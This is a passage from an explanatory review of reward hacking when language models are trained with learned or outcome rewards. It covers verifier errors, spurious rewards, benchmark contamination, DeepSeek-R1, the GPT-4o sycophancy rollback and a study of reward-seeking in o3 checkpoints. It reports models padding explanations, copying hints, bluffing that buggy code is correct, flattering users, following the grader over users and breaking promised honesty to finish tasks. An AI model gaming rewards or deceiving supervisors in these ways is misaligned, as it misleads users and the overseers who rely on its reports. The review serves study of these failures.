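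The size of the reward model hardly mattered. With a Qwen2.5-7B policy, reward models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters led to averages of 32.0%, 32.6% and 31.8%. Larger reward models clearly helped in the simulated experiments by Gao and colleagues, where the reward model was fixed. Regular correction may compensate for small size, or the policy may be learning mostly from the outcome reward.

### Training on the optimised reward model alone

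Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, did remove the outcome reward in one experiment. They trained models to operate a computer, play ALFWorld and write code. For the computer and game tasks, a generative reward model reads each step of a run and gives three independent verdicts, $S_1$ to $S_3$, each +1 or −1. The run's outcome $O$ is also +1 or −1, and the step's reward is

$$R = O + \frac{\lambda}{3}\,(S_1 + S_2 + S_3)$$

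where $\lambda$ is normally 1. This reward trains the policy. It also trains the reward model, because each verdict earns $R \times S_j$, which the method standardises across the three verdicts as GRPO does across answers.

If a step in a failed run has two approvals and one disapproval, its reward is $R$ = −1 + 0.33 = −0.67. Each approval receives −0.67 and the disapproval receives +0.67, so the reward model becomes more likely to disapprove of such steps. In a successful run, $R$ would be 1.33 and training would favour approval.

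With $\lambda = 1$, the outcome therefore decides every split vote. But if all three verdicts agree, they earn the same reward and the reward model learns nothing from the step. A reward model that approves an exploit 95% of the time produces a split vote only 14% of the time, so it would be slow to correct its worst mistakes.

The table shows success rates. Every trained version uses the outcome reward as well as the step scores. In the last row, a language model also makes tasks easier or harder to suit the policy.

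| Training | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, new | Computer use, familiar | Computer use, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 44.9% | 40.4% | 16.1% |
| Fixed reward model | 51.1% | 59.3% | 48.3% | 19.8% |
| Updated reward model | 55.6% | 61.8% | 49.6% | 20.0% |
| Updated reward model, adapted tasks | 60.2% | 63.6% | 52.1% | 21.3% |

Updating the reward model helped in ALFWorld but made little difference in computer use, especially on new kinds of tasks. The familiar computer tasks appear to be the ones used in training, so the new tasks are the better test.

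Wang and colleagues trained a computer-use policy on the optimised reward model's step scores alone. It did better than a policy trained only on outcomes, which were checked by human-written scripts for each task. The paper shows this result as a training curve, without final scores, but it is still evidence that a learned reward does not always need an outcome reward beside it during policy training. Gadetsky and colleagues had already found similar evidence using their unsupervised reward model with two Qwen Math policies.

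Past outcome labels explain some of the result. The reward model had learned from the outcomes of earlier runs, apparently on the same tasks, so information from the checking scripts still reached the policy indirectly. But the reward model was already good at judging steps before any training on outcomes, when it agreed with a stronger model on 86.0% of computer-use steps. The full method raised this to 91.3%. Accuracy at predicting final outcomes rose from 55.2% to 60.4%.

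Step scores can also distinguish better moves from worse ones when every attempt at a task fails, an advantage that doesn't depend on past labels. Wang and colleagues don't report a run that trains a policy on the original reward model's scores alone, which would show how much the outcome labels contributed.

They did vary $\lambda$ for the reward model in ALFWorld. At $\lambda = 4$, where the majority verdict overrides the outcome, the reward model's agreement with the stronger model on steps rose from 55.5% to 57.4%, while its accuracy at predicting outcomes fell from 62.4% to 60.2%. These differences may be noise. By the formulas above, $\lambda = 1/4$ should train the reward model exactly as $\lambda = 1$ does, yet agreement on steps was 3.7 points lower at $\lambda = 1/4$.

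### Linking each step to the final answer

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, kept the reward model fixed during policy training and changed what its step scores mean. Their method, Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM), predicts the probability $h(t)$ that a solution first goes wrong at step $t$, given that the earlier steps were right. The probability that a solution with $T$ steps is correct, and the reward for each step, are then

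$$S = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \big(1 - h(t)\big), \qquad r_t = \log\big(1 - h(t)\big)$$

so the step rewards add up to $\log S$. Lightman and colleagues also multiplied step probabilities to score a solution, but their labels applied to the steps individually. CRM trains the product against the outcome. The loss is $-\log S$ for a solution with a correct final answer and $-\log(1-S)$ for one with a wrong answer. Wrong solutions have a further term, $-\log p(z)$, where $z$ is the labelled position of the first error and

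$$p(z) = h(z) \prod_{t<z} \big(1 - h(t)\big)$$

Five steps with $h = 0.05$ earn about −0.05 each, for a total of −0.26 and an $S$ of 0.77. Five more steps of the same kind would lower the total to −0.51. No step earns more than 0, so padding can't raise the total the way it does with ordinary summed step scores.

The team trained CRM and its closest rivals on Math-Shepherd, then used them to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. One rival, PQM, learns to rank steps. The table shows the average reported accuracy on all six mathematics tests and a separate average for the three largest, because the other three have only 30 or 40 problems each.

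| Reward | Six tests | Three largest tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process reward model | 36.9% | 46.8% |
| PQM | 36.6% | 46.8% |
| Minimum step score (Cheng and colleagues) | 42.2% | 47.8% |
| CRM | 48.5% | 52.4% |
| Verifier | 43.7% | 50.9% |
| PRIME, including its verifier | 44.5% | 50.5% |
| CRM plus verifier | 49.7% | 55.2% |

On the larger tests, CRM alone was 1.5 points ahead of the verifier, which could be chance. Its lead over the other two reward models trained on the same data is more convincing. With those two, the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell, and the answers became long and repetitive. One policy began a problem about an arithmetic sequence sensibly and then wrote "Sum of the first 9 terms" over and over. Zhang and colleagues saw no such collapse with CRM.

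The logarithm alone doesn't explain this stability. Taking the logarithm of the ordinary reward model's scores made the policy's answers very short. This makes sense because every step adds a penalty, so shorter answers are penalized less. CRM creates the same incentive, yet its policy kept writing full solutions, presumably because of how CRM learns its probabilities. The logarithm still mattered, since using $1 - h(t)$ without it as the reward also led to hacking.

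Zhang and colleagues justify the formula with a theorem on reward shaping, under which adding the change in a "potential" at each step leaves the best policy unchanged. Cui and colleagues make a similar argument for PRIME. The theorem's usual form for tasks that end requires the same potential at every end point, but $\log S$ differs between answers. A wrong answer with too high an $S$ still receives too much reward. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee CRM's resistance to hacking, which is an experimental result from one policy.

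Outcome labels alone were also not enough for CRM. Without the first-error labels, its accuracy at picking the best of several answers fell from 47.0% with 8 answers to 38.2% with 128, the usual sign of over-optimisation. With all the labels, it rose from 53.0% to 56.6%. These results seem to conflict with the finding in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* that step labels added nothing, although the two methods use different formulas. Math-Shepherd's step labels come from outcomes, because they record whether attempts to continue from a step reached the known answer.

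### Other model families and the end of outcome labels

Almost all the policies in these studies are Qwen models. Cui and colleagues also trained RhoMath-1.1B, but only to compare PRIME with another training method, not to compare updated and frozen reward models. Zhang and colleagues built a Llama-based version of CRM for choosing among answers, but the only policy they trained was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has improved even when trained with random rewards.

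Wang and colleagues trained only Qwen policies too, but they also tested the ALFWorld reward model on games played by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Over training, its agreement with a stronger model rose from 56.5% to 72.7% on Llama's games and from 47.0% to 56.4% on Qwen's. Training on Qwen's games evidently improved the reward model's scoring of Llama's games as well. A Llama policy trained with this reward model could still find exploits that never appeared in Qwen's games.

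There is little evidence on how long the benefit lasts once outcome labels stop. The frozen EurusPRM became less accurate within about 200 steps. In Choudhury's ALFWorld run, where the reward model had also learned from outcomes, success began to fall after about 400 steps. CRM stayed stable throughout its run. None of these papers reports stopping the reward model's updates partway through a run while continuing to train the policy, which would measure the effect directly.

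PRIME's verifier grades every answer, and a developer who can do that already has an outcome reward. If grading a small sample were enough to keep a reward model accurate, the method could extend to tasks where each check takes a person's time. None of the three studies varied the share of answers graded during policy training.

Updates can also use other signals. Liu and colleagues list several recent methods that do this. One updates the reward model and the policy as new human choices arrive, and another, EvoRubrics, revises the scoring criteria as the policy improves. Some developers also update their critics during training, as discussed later.

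## Evidence that outcome rewards also fail and also depend on the model

An outcome check doesn't guarantee stable training. In one HERO experiment, training Qwen with the verifier alone left its accuracy on the easily checked tests slightly lower than at the start. Verifiers also accept some wrong answers, and a policy can exploit these false positives just as it can exploit answers that a learned reward overrates.

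### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

Measuring the harm from a verifier's mistakes requires knowing how good each answer really is. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can calculate this exactly. The policy explains why a set of access rules allows or blocks a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the target domain. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can find every minimal sufficient reason, which is a set of features that settles the decision by itself but would not if any feature were dropped.

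The true reward is mainly an F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$. Precision $P$ is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason, and recall $R$ is the share of a minimal reason that the explanation covers. If three features settle a decision, citing only those three gives a score of 1. Citing those three and five others gives a precision of 0.375, a recall of 1 and a score of 0.55.

The team degraded this exact check in seven ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against each version for 150 steps. The policy's true reward was 0.731 before training. Two numbers in a cell come from runs with different random seeds.

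| Verifier | Flaw | Final true reward | Steps with no signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check | None | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Outcome only | Checks only the verdict, "allow" or "block" | 0.714 | 137 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores unnecessary features | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
| Recall only | Ignores unnecessary features | 0.692 | 75 |
| Noise, 5% | Misreads 5% of features | 0.821 | 0 |
| Noise, 15% | Misreads 15% of features | 0.678, 0.648 | 0, 0 |
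| Noise, 30% | Misreads 30% of features | 0.641 | 0 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses similar features | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one access rule | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
| Language-model judge | Uses a model to read the explanation | 0.865 | 26 |

The policy hacked the sufficiency and recall-only verifiers by padding its explanations. In one sufficiency run, the average number of cited features rose from 5.1 to 8.6. In the other, the policy earned a reward of 0.940 on new requests while its true reward fell to 0.667.

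The outcome-only verifier failed differently. Nearly every answer already had the right verdict, so the reward reached its maximum almost immediately. In 137 of the 150 steps, the rewards within each group were equal and the policy learned nothing. The policy's final true reward was within the margin of error of its starting value. The language-model judge, which is a learned reward, did about as well as the exact check. That comparison rests on one run per verifier, but it is a direct exception to the rule that outcome rewards work better.

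Arunkumar and colleagues could largely predict these results by testing the verifiers beforehand. They measured selection error, the probability that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations. It was 0.504 for the outcome-only verifier, which is about chance, and 0.208 for the sufficiency verifier. For the same amount of misranking, verifiers that scored explanations too high did 2.3 times as much harm as those that scored them too low.

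The harm varied when the team repeated the experiment with different software and models. Compared with the exact check, the sufficiency verifier reduced true reward by 0.218 in the original runs, but by only 0.017 to 0.096 in the ten new ones. Part of the variation came from the starting policy. The exploit did more damage when the policy started out more skilled, perhaps because a weaker policy could not yet carry it out reliably. Phi-3.5-mini lost 0.017 when it started at 0.672, but 0.087 when it was better prepared and started at 0.764.

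### When accepted errors crowd out correct answers

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses a verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is the usual name for training on outcome checks.) Let $p$ be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Accuracy is then $p(1-q)$. If $p$ rises from 50% to 60% while $q$ rises from 20% to 40%, the average reward rises but accuracy falls from 40% to 36%.

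Under the closed form from the theory section, $q$ would never change for a single prompt, because all accepted answers have the same reward and gain probability by the same factor. Real training changes shared parameters in small steps, and then $q$ can move. Moya and colleagues derive its rate of change:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{q}{1-q} = p(1-p)\Big[(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\|s_H - s_G\|^2\Big]$$

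Here $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ are the directions in parameter space that make correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers more likely, respectively. The product $(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N)$ is positive when changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones favour accepted errors even more. The other term is never negative and grows with $q$, so accepted errors can spread faster as they become more common.

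The result therefore depends on where a policy starts. In a simulated choice problem with a fixed verifier, accuracy rose throughout training when 10% of the answers the verifier accepted at the start were wrong. When 30% were wrong, accuracy rose and then fell, and when 50% were wrong, it fell from the beginning. So an outcome reward can help one policy and harm another, as the learned reward did with models A and B.

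More detailed training logs wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose a verifier accepts both 14 and 7 as answers to the fraction problem. Training would produce the same answers, rewards and updates whether or not 7 was correct, so the training record can't be used to tell whether 7 is an error. Moya and colleagues prove that no method using only this record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking correct answers. A KL penalty has the same limitation. The theorem doesn't rule out using information from outside the record, such as doing the arithmetic independently.

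The paper's remedy is to audit some accepted answers for true correctness. Each update then also pushes the policy away from the errors found, adjusted so that this does not slow the rise in overall acceptance. The paper tests this by training Qwen2-0.5B to replace digits according to given rules, with a verifier that checks only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with the last two digits right and the others wrong. Ordinary GRPO reached 99.4% acceptance but only 2.2% accuracy because the policy learned to copy the hint. Accuracy reached 97.2% when every accepted answer was audited and 95.2% when a quarter of them were.

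This is a much better result than Gadetsky and colleagues got by checking 10% of problems, but the conditions were easier. The audits were always right, and the policy had been trained on both correct answers and the exploit before reinforcement learning began, so there were plenty of both to audit.

### Errors that repeat across prompts

Two verifiers with the same number of false positives can have very different effects. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) showed this in *Wrong the Same Way* with a tiny language model of about 100,000 parameters and 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct product and one wrong number. They kept the number of accepted errors constant and changed how many problems shared the same wrong number.

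Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had its own wrong number, training reduced this share to 2.5%, and accuracy reached 97.4%. When all 64 problems shared the same wrong number, the share ended at 16.0% and accuracy at 84.0%. That increase in errors is within the noise, but with sampled GRPO the share rose by 66 percentage points.

A simplified calculation shows why sharing matters. Suppose the verifier accepts a certain wrong number on a share $u$ of the problems, and accepts a share $V$ of all the policy's answers. After subtraction of the average reward, the number has an advantage of $1-V$ where the verifier accepts it and $-V$ where it does not. If the policy writes the number equally often on every problem, the average push is

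$$u(1-V) - (1-u)V = u - V$$

A number accepted on 30% of problems therefore becomes more likely when the policy passes 20% of the time, but less likely when the policy passes 60%. An update on one problem affects the others because all the problems share the model's parameters. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the model, the dependence on $u$ disappeared. The formula is only a guide to the direction of change, because it ignores other effects of about the same size. Whether errors grew overall also depended on the learning rate.

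The number of errors a repair removes is a poor guide to its value. The team compared two repairs that removed equally many false positives. One targeted a wrong answer common to all the problems, and the other targeted scattered wrong answers. Accuracy was 8 points higher with the first repair than with the second at the standard learning rate, and 38 points higher at three times that rate.

This may partly explain why outcome rewards tend to be steadier than learned ones. A policy can exploit a gap in one program's tests only on that program, whereas a reward model that overrates empty answers may do so on every prompt. The experiment didn't include a reward model, so this is a conjecture. Outcome checks can also have general loopholes, for example if the policy can edit the test file.

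### Rewards for unchecked claims

Some outcome rewards give credit for a claim that the checking program can't confirm. A test can prove that code has a bug, but code that passes every available test may still have one. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied a reward that gives the policy $b$ whenever it calls a program correct, and $r$ when it calls the program buggy and provides an input on which the program fails. A policy that bluffs by calling a buggy program correct therefore always receives $b$.

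If each of the policy's attempts to find a failing input succeeds with probability $p$, an attempt earns $pr$ on average, so training should favour honesty when $pr/b$ is above 1. In tests on code, logic puzzles and school mathematics, no run above that threshold collapsed into bluffing. Some runs slightly below it also stayed honest, because the policy improved at the task before bluffing took over.

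The clearest contrast comes from two versions of a Qwen2.5-3B model on logic puzzles. The original had a success rate $p$ of 0.66, which rose to 0.77 after extra training with a reward given only for checked answers. With $r/b$ at about 1.39, $pr/b$ is 0.92 for the original and 1.07 for the version with extra training. The original was at most 47% honest after 160 steps, while the version with extra training stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs. Both had the same reward, architecture and pretraining, so the difference came from the extra training alone.

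Increasing the reward for finding bugs helps only up to a point. When the team raised $pr/b$ to 3, both code models labeled about half of the correct programs as buggy.

### Random and wrong rewards

Whether a reward with no useful information improves accuracy can depend on the model. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with several 0-or-1 rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 started at 49.4% and rose by 29.1 points with correct labels, 24.1 points when only answers matching a known wrong label earned a reward, and 21.4 points when the reward was random. With the same random reward, Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse.

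A habit from pretraining explains part of the difference. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. Those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to about 95%. If the two accuracy rates had stayed the same, that change alone would have raised overall accuracy to about 59%, accounting for nearly half of the observed gain.

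The habit of using Python doesn't help every model. When Shao and colleagues made each answer start with a sentence proposing to use Python, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but fell from 41.6% to 22.2% for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B and from 36.8% to 15.2% for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. A reward that strengthens this habit without measuring correctness would therefore help the first model and harm the other two.

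A random reward's advantages average zero, so it is less clear why it should strengthen any habit. Shao and colleagues point to GRPO's clipping rule, which limits changes in a token's probability relative to its old value. With a limit of 20%, a token at 50% can gain 10 percentage points, while a token at 1% can gain only 0.2. Common behaviour can therefore increase more. Without clipping, random rewards no longer gave reliable gains.

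Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this explanation, and the mechanism is still unsettled. They calculate that the clipping bias is too small to teach the policy anything useful and mainly makes the policy's answers less varied, which doesn't by itself improve accuracy. In their experiments, random rewards also helped some models from the Llama and QwQ families. They suggest instead that stronger models benefit because they write fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce by accident.

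### The contamination objection

Another possibility is that Qwen's training data included the test questions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the question word for word 54.6% of the time and answered 53.6% of the incomplete questions correctly. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released after the Qwen models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's figures dropped to 0% and 2%.

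The team then generated new arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised. On these, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards made training unstable with no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged the model. Shao and colleagues similarly found that correct labels had a clear advantage on the 2025 AIME, which is newer than the models, while the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) links the gains to changes in particular layers, which it associates with a shift from reasoning to memorised answers.

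Wu and colleagues also found that the usual starting scores are too low. The base Qwen models do much worse when the prompt uses the official chat format, which wasn't in their pretraining data. Much of the apparent improvement on MATH-500 only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to the level it could reach without that format.

Contamination is therefore a strong explanation for the size of the MATH-500 gains. It doesn't explain every result, since random rewards have also improved another model's performance on newly generated problems.

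### Two checkpoints with identical samples

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, compared two saved versions of OLMo-2-7B on generated arithmetic word problems. The earlier version came from the end of general pretraining, and the later one had trained on another 5 billion tokens of selected, more task-focused text. The team had each version write a set of answers, assigned random rewards to the answers, and trained both versions on each set. Each row of the table averages 16 runs.

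| Answers written by | Version trained | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 points | 57.0% |

This test is unusually well controlled because the two versions in each pair had the same architecture, size, answers and rewards. A short period of extra training changed how the model responded to the same data. This result also counts against Chen and colleagues' explanation, since both versions trained on the same wrong answers with the same accidental rewards.

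But the averages hide large differences between runs. When the later version trained on its own fresh answers, four of eight runs reached 59% to 77.5% and the others gained much less. Across twelve checkpoints from this later stage of training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. Mao and colleagues may therefore disagree with Wu's team less than it first appears, since both found random rewards unreliable.

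Correct rewards were far more dependable. They raised the earlier checkpoint's score from 2.5% by an average of 79.5 points, while random rewards on newly generated answers from the same checkpoint added 4.3 points. The checkpoint had evidently learned enough to improve substantially, but only with an outcome reward.

### Comparing rewards on one model family

These results make it hard to interpret the common experimental design that compares a trained policy only with the untrained model. Suppose a new learned reward improves Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 25 points on MATH-500. Random rewards gave 21.4 points in the experiment above, so only the remaining 3.6 can count as evidence that the learned reward recognises good answers. The right baseline is a policy trained for equally long on random rewards.

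A random-reward baseline doesn't show whether a result will carry over to another model family. Shao and colleagues repeated two published methods, majority voting and training on a single labelled problem, and found that both worked well on Qwen models but often gave no gain on others. Failure on Llama also doesn't show that a learned reward is bad. The reward may still rank answers well, and the policy may lack a good behaviour for it to strengthen.

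The same caution applies to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gains with CRM and with the unsupervised process reward model, although comparing rewards on the same policy is still useful. A convincing test would add a second model family and use problems written after both models' training data was collected.

### Predicting when hacking begins

A policy's initial rate of hacking doesn't determine when hacking becomes dominant. *SimHack* shows that other factors matter, based on 325 coding runs. These runs trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems with a deliberate loophole. In one version, the policy could replace the tests with its own. In the other, it could write code that returned the expected outputs for a few visible examples. Hacking counted as dominant once half of the sampled answers exploited the loophole.

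Hacking began earlier when there were more answers per problem, because a larger group is more likely to contain a rare exploit. If 1% of answers are exploits, a group of 16 contains at least one 15% of the time, while a group of 64 does so 47% of the time. The learning rate and the order of the problems also affected when hacking began, and runs with identical settings differed by chance.

GRPO's advantages illustrate the effect of problem order. Suppose 16 answers include one successful exploit and no correct solution. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the exploit's advantage is +3.87. If eight of the other answers are correct, it falls to +0.88. Starting with easy problems leaves the hard ones for later, and those have few correct answers to lower an exploit's advantage. This may be why that order led to earlier hacking than many alternatives.

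*SimHack* also introduces a simulator that tracks the chances of a correct answer, an exploit or another failure on each problem. It learns from a few completed runs how a result on one problem changes those chances on the others. After learning from ten runs of the small model, it predicted the median start of hacking in eight new set-ups for the larger model with an error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five actual runs of each set-up.

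The team used the simulator to choose four problem orders. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four standard ones. The method only delays hacking, but the delay is useful to a developer who plans to stop at the first signs of it. The method also needs a detector for the exploit and earlier runs on the same set of problems, so it can't help with a loophole that nobody has noticed.

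### Which failures a better check would remove

A more accurate check would remove exploits that depend on a particular false positive. Checking every digit would make copying the hint useless in the digit-replacement task, and a penalty for unnecessary features would stop the padded explanations. For code, more tests would leave fewer bugs for a policy to bluff about, but would rarely rule out every bug.

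Accuracy alone wouldn't help if the verifier checked too little. In the access-rule task, the outcome-only verifier made no mistakes about the verdicts, but it gave no further training signal once the policy got them right, so the policy's reasons needed to be checked as well.

Even a perfect check can't reinforce answers that the policy never writes, and it wouldn't make different models learn equally well. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo checkpoints that both solved 3.5% of the arithmetic problems before reinforcement learning. After the same training on correct rewards, the best run reached 8.5% from one checkpoint and 55% from the other.

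## Reports from developers and tests of released models

Most of the experiments so far used policies with fewer than 10 billion parameters and ran for a few hundred steps. Developers train much larger models for far longer, and some have described how their rewards behaved. Few outsiders have the computing power to check these accounts. Developers also choose what to disclose, and they usually change several things between models.

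### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek used a learned reward for mathematics in *DeepSeekMath*, and accuracy rose. A year later it had stopped using learned rewards for reasoning tasks. R1-Zero is one of two models described in its technical report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which *Nature* later published. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps on reasoning tasks alone, starting from a base model with 671 billion parameters. The reward gave equal weight to passing an outcome check and following the required format. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

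DeepSeek says it avoided reward models here, whether they score final answers or steps, because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training and because retraining them would take a lot of computing power and complicate the process. The objection to retraining also applies to methods that keep updating the reward model, such as PRIME.

The KL penalty was too weak to make up for a bad reward. Its weight was 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the policy could end up very far from its starting point. A learned reward would probably not have stayed accurate over that distance.

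The second model, R1, also had to write, chat and answer general questions, so DeepSeek trained two reward models for it. The one for helpfulness was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, judged each pair four times with the answers in random order, and the team kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. They also matched the lengths of preferred and rejected answers to make the reward model less likely to favour long ones. The other reward model was trained on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labelled "safe" or "unsafe".

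DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of reinforcement learning. It warns that more steps with these rewards may lead to reward hacking. The table shows scores before and after this stage.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat) | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (chat) | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| Codeforces rating (programming) | 1746 | 2029 |
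| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 78.1 | 79.8 |

The chat scores warrant some caution because they come from another language model, GPT-4-Turbo. DeepSeek-V3 also used ArenaHard's prompt format to judge the training pairs, so the gain on ArenaHard may partly reflect how closely the reward model imitates that kind of judgment. The Codeforces rating depends on working code, but its rise is weak evidence about the learned reward because the same training stage included outcome rewards for programming.

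In an appendix, DeepSeek reports a run with the helpfulness reward model in which the reward rose while performance on Codeforces fell. DeepSeek attributes this to systematic biases in the reward model. The curve resembles those of Gao and colleagues, with a test of real programming in place of a gold model. Because a helpfulness reward model isn't meant to measure programming skill, the curve shows that training on it damaged another ability, not that answers became less helpful. The evidence is a single curve, and in the accompanying text DeepSeek doesn't give the mixture of rewards or say whether the result was repeatable.

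DeepSeek trained R1 with outcome rewards on some prompts and preference rewards on others, whereas HERO used both to score the same answer. R1's outcome rewards therefore could not lower the reward for an exploit in a story, for example. On general prompts, DeepSeek limited reward hacking mainly by stopping training early, and it describes large-scale reinforcement learning for tasks such as writing as an open problem.

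### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Three days later, OpenAI began withdrawing it because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists flattery, validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions among the effects.

In the post-mortem, which Willison (2025) praises for its detail, OpenAI explains that it first fine-tunes a pretrained model on ideal responses, then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI says this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy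 in check.

A reward can lose influence without becoming less accurate if another signal is given more weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary reward model scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the feedback signal scores the flattering answer 1.5 points higher. If the feedback signal has 20% of the total weight, the honest answer leads by 0.5 points. At 50%, the flattering answer leads by 0.25 points. The order changes when the feedback signal's weight passes 40%.

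Before the release, OpenAI asked its testers to focus on tone and style and gave them no explicit instructions about sycophancy, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but it did well in A/B tests, which compare how users respond to two versions, and OpenAI released it.

I think the A/B tests were a poor safeguard against this fault because, like the new reward, they measured users' immediate approval. A gold model can share its proxy's errors in the same way.

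Unlike in most of the earlier cases, the signal that had worked here was probably not an outcome check, because no program can check whether a reply is too flattering. One learned reward can evidently limit the damage from another, at least while their weights stay in balance. OpenAI attributed the damage to several changes together, so it is less certain how much came from the thumbs ratings.

### Kimi K2's critic

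Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, kept a learned reward for subjective tasks when it trained Kimi K2 in 2025. A critic built from the model itself compared answers to open-ended prompts using written criteria. To tie the critic's judgments to outcomes, Moonshot also updated it during reinforcement learning using the policy's recent answers to tasks with checkable results.

If the critic preferred the fluent wrong answer to the fraction problem, for instance, the outcome check would correct it, changing parameters that the critic also uses to judge stories. The hope is that better judgment on mathematics and code will carry over to tasks without an answer key. This resembles the updates in PRIME, except that the outcomes come from tasks other than those on which the policy most needs the critic.

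The main uncertainty is whether the improvement carries over. Accuracy in one area doesn't guarantee accuracy in another, as the benchmark results of Malik and colleagues showed for mathematics and safety. Some exploits would also never appear in the verifiable tasks. If a policy learned to put the word "galactic" in every story, correct verdicts on its algebra would not teach the critic to penalize the habit.

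Written criteria might catch such a habit if someone thought to include it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that Kimi K2 used explicit criteria in both data creation and policy training. It also describes Self-Principled Critique Tuning, in which a judge writes its own principles for each task and learns from rule-based rewards for its verdicts. To measure the benefit of Moonshot's updates, a developer could train the same policy with a fixed critic and with an updated one, then ask people to rate the stories.

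### Reward-seeking during OpenAI's o3 training

Besides particular exploits, a policy may learn a more general tendency to work out what the grader rewards and act accordingly. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). A reward-seeking model can look well behaved as long as the grader rewards what the developer intended, so the researchers changed what models believed about the grader and measured how the models' behaviour changed.

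Researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For the first copy, the documents described a grader that preferred one style of Python code and users who preferred another. For the second copy, the preferences were swapped. A model guided only by users' wishes should write in the users' preferred style in both cases. The documents had to give the grader and the users conflicting preferences because a model that read only about the grader might assume that users wanted the same thing.

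The team scored the difference in log-odds. Let $p$ be how often the model shows a behaviour when the grader wants it and the other party opposes it, and let $q$ be how often it does so when the two swap sides. The score is then

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

A positive value means the model tends to follow the grader. As a check, the team trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified each version's target.

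They then tested checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models followed the grader over users or OpenAI's leadership more often as training continued. Results for comparisons that didn't involve the grader changed much less.

In another test, the model promised its supervisor to be honest, but could finish its task only by breaking that promise. The figures show how often it broke the promise.

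| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The change in the gap is more informative than the rates, which don't estimate how often o3 normally breaks promises. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its original level, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. All of these measurements come from intermediate checkpoints, and the released o3 had further training.

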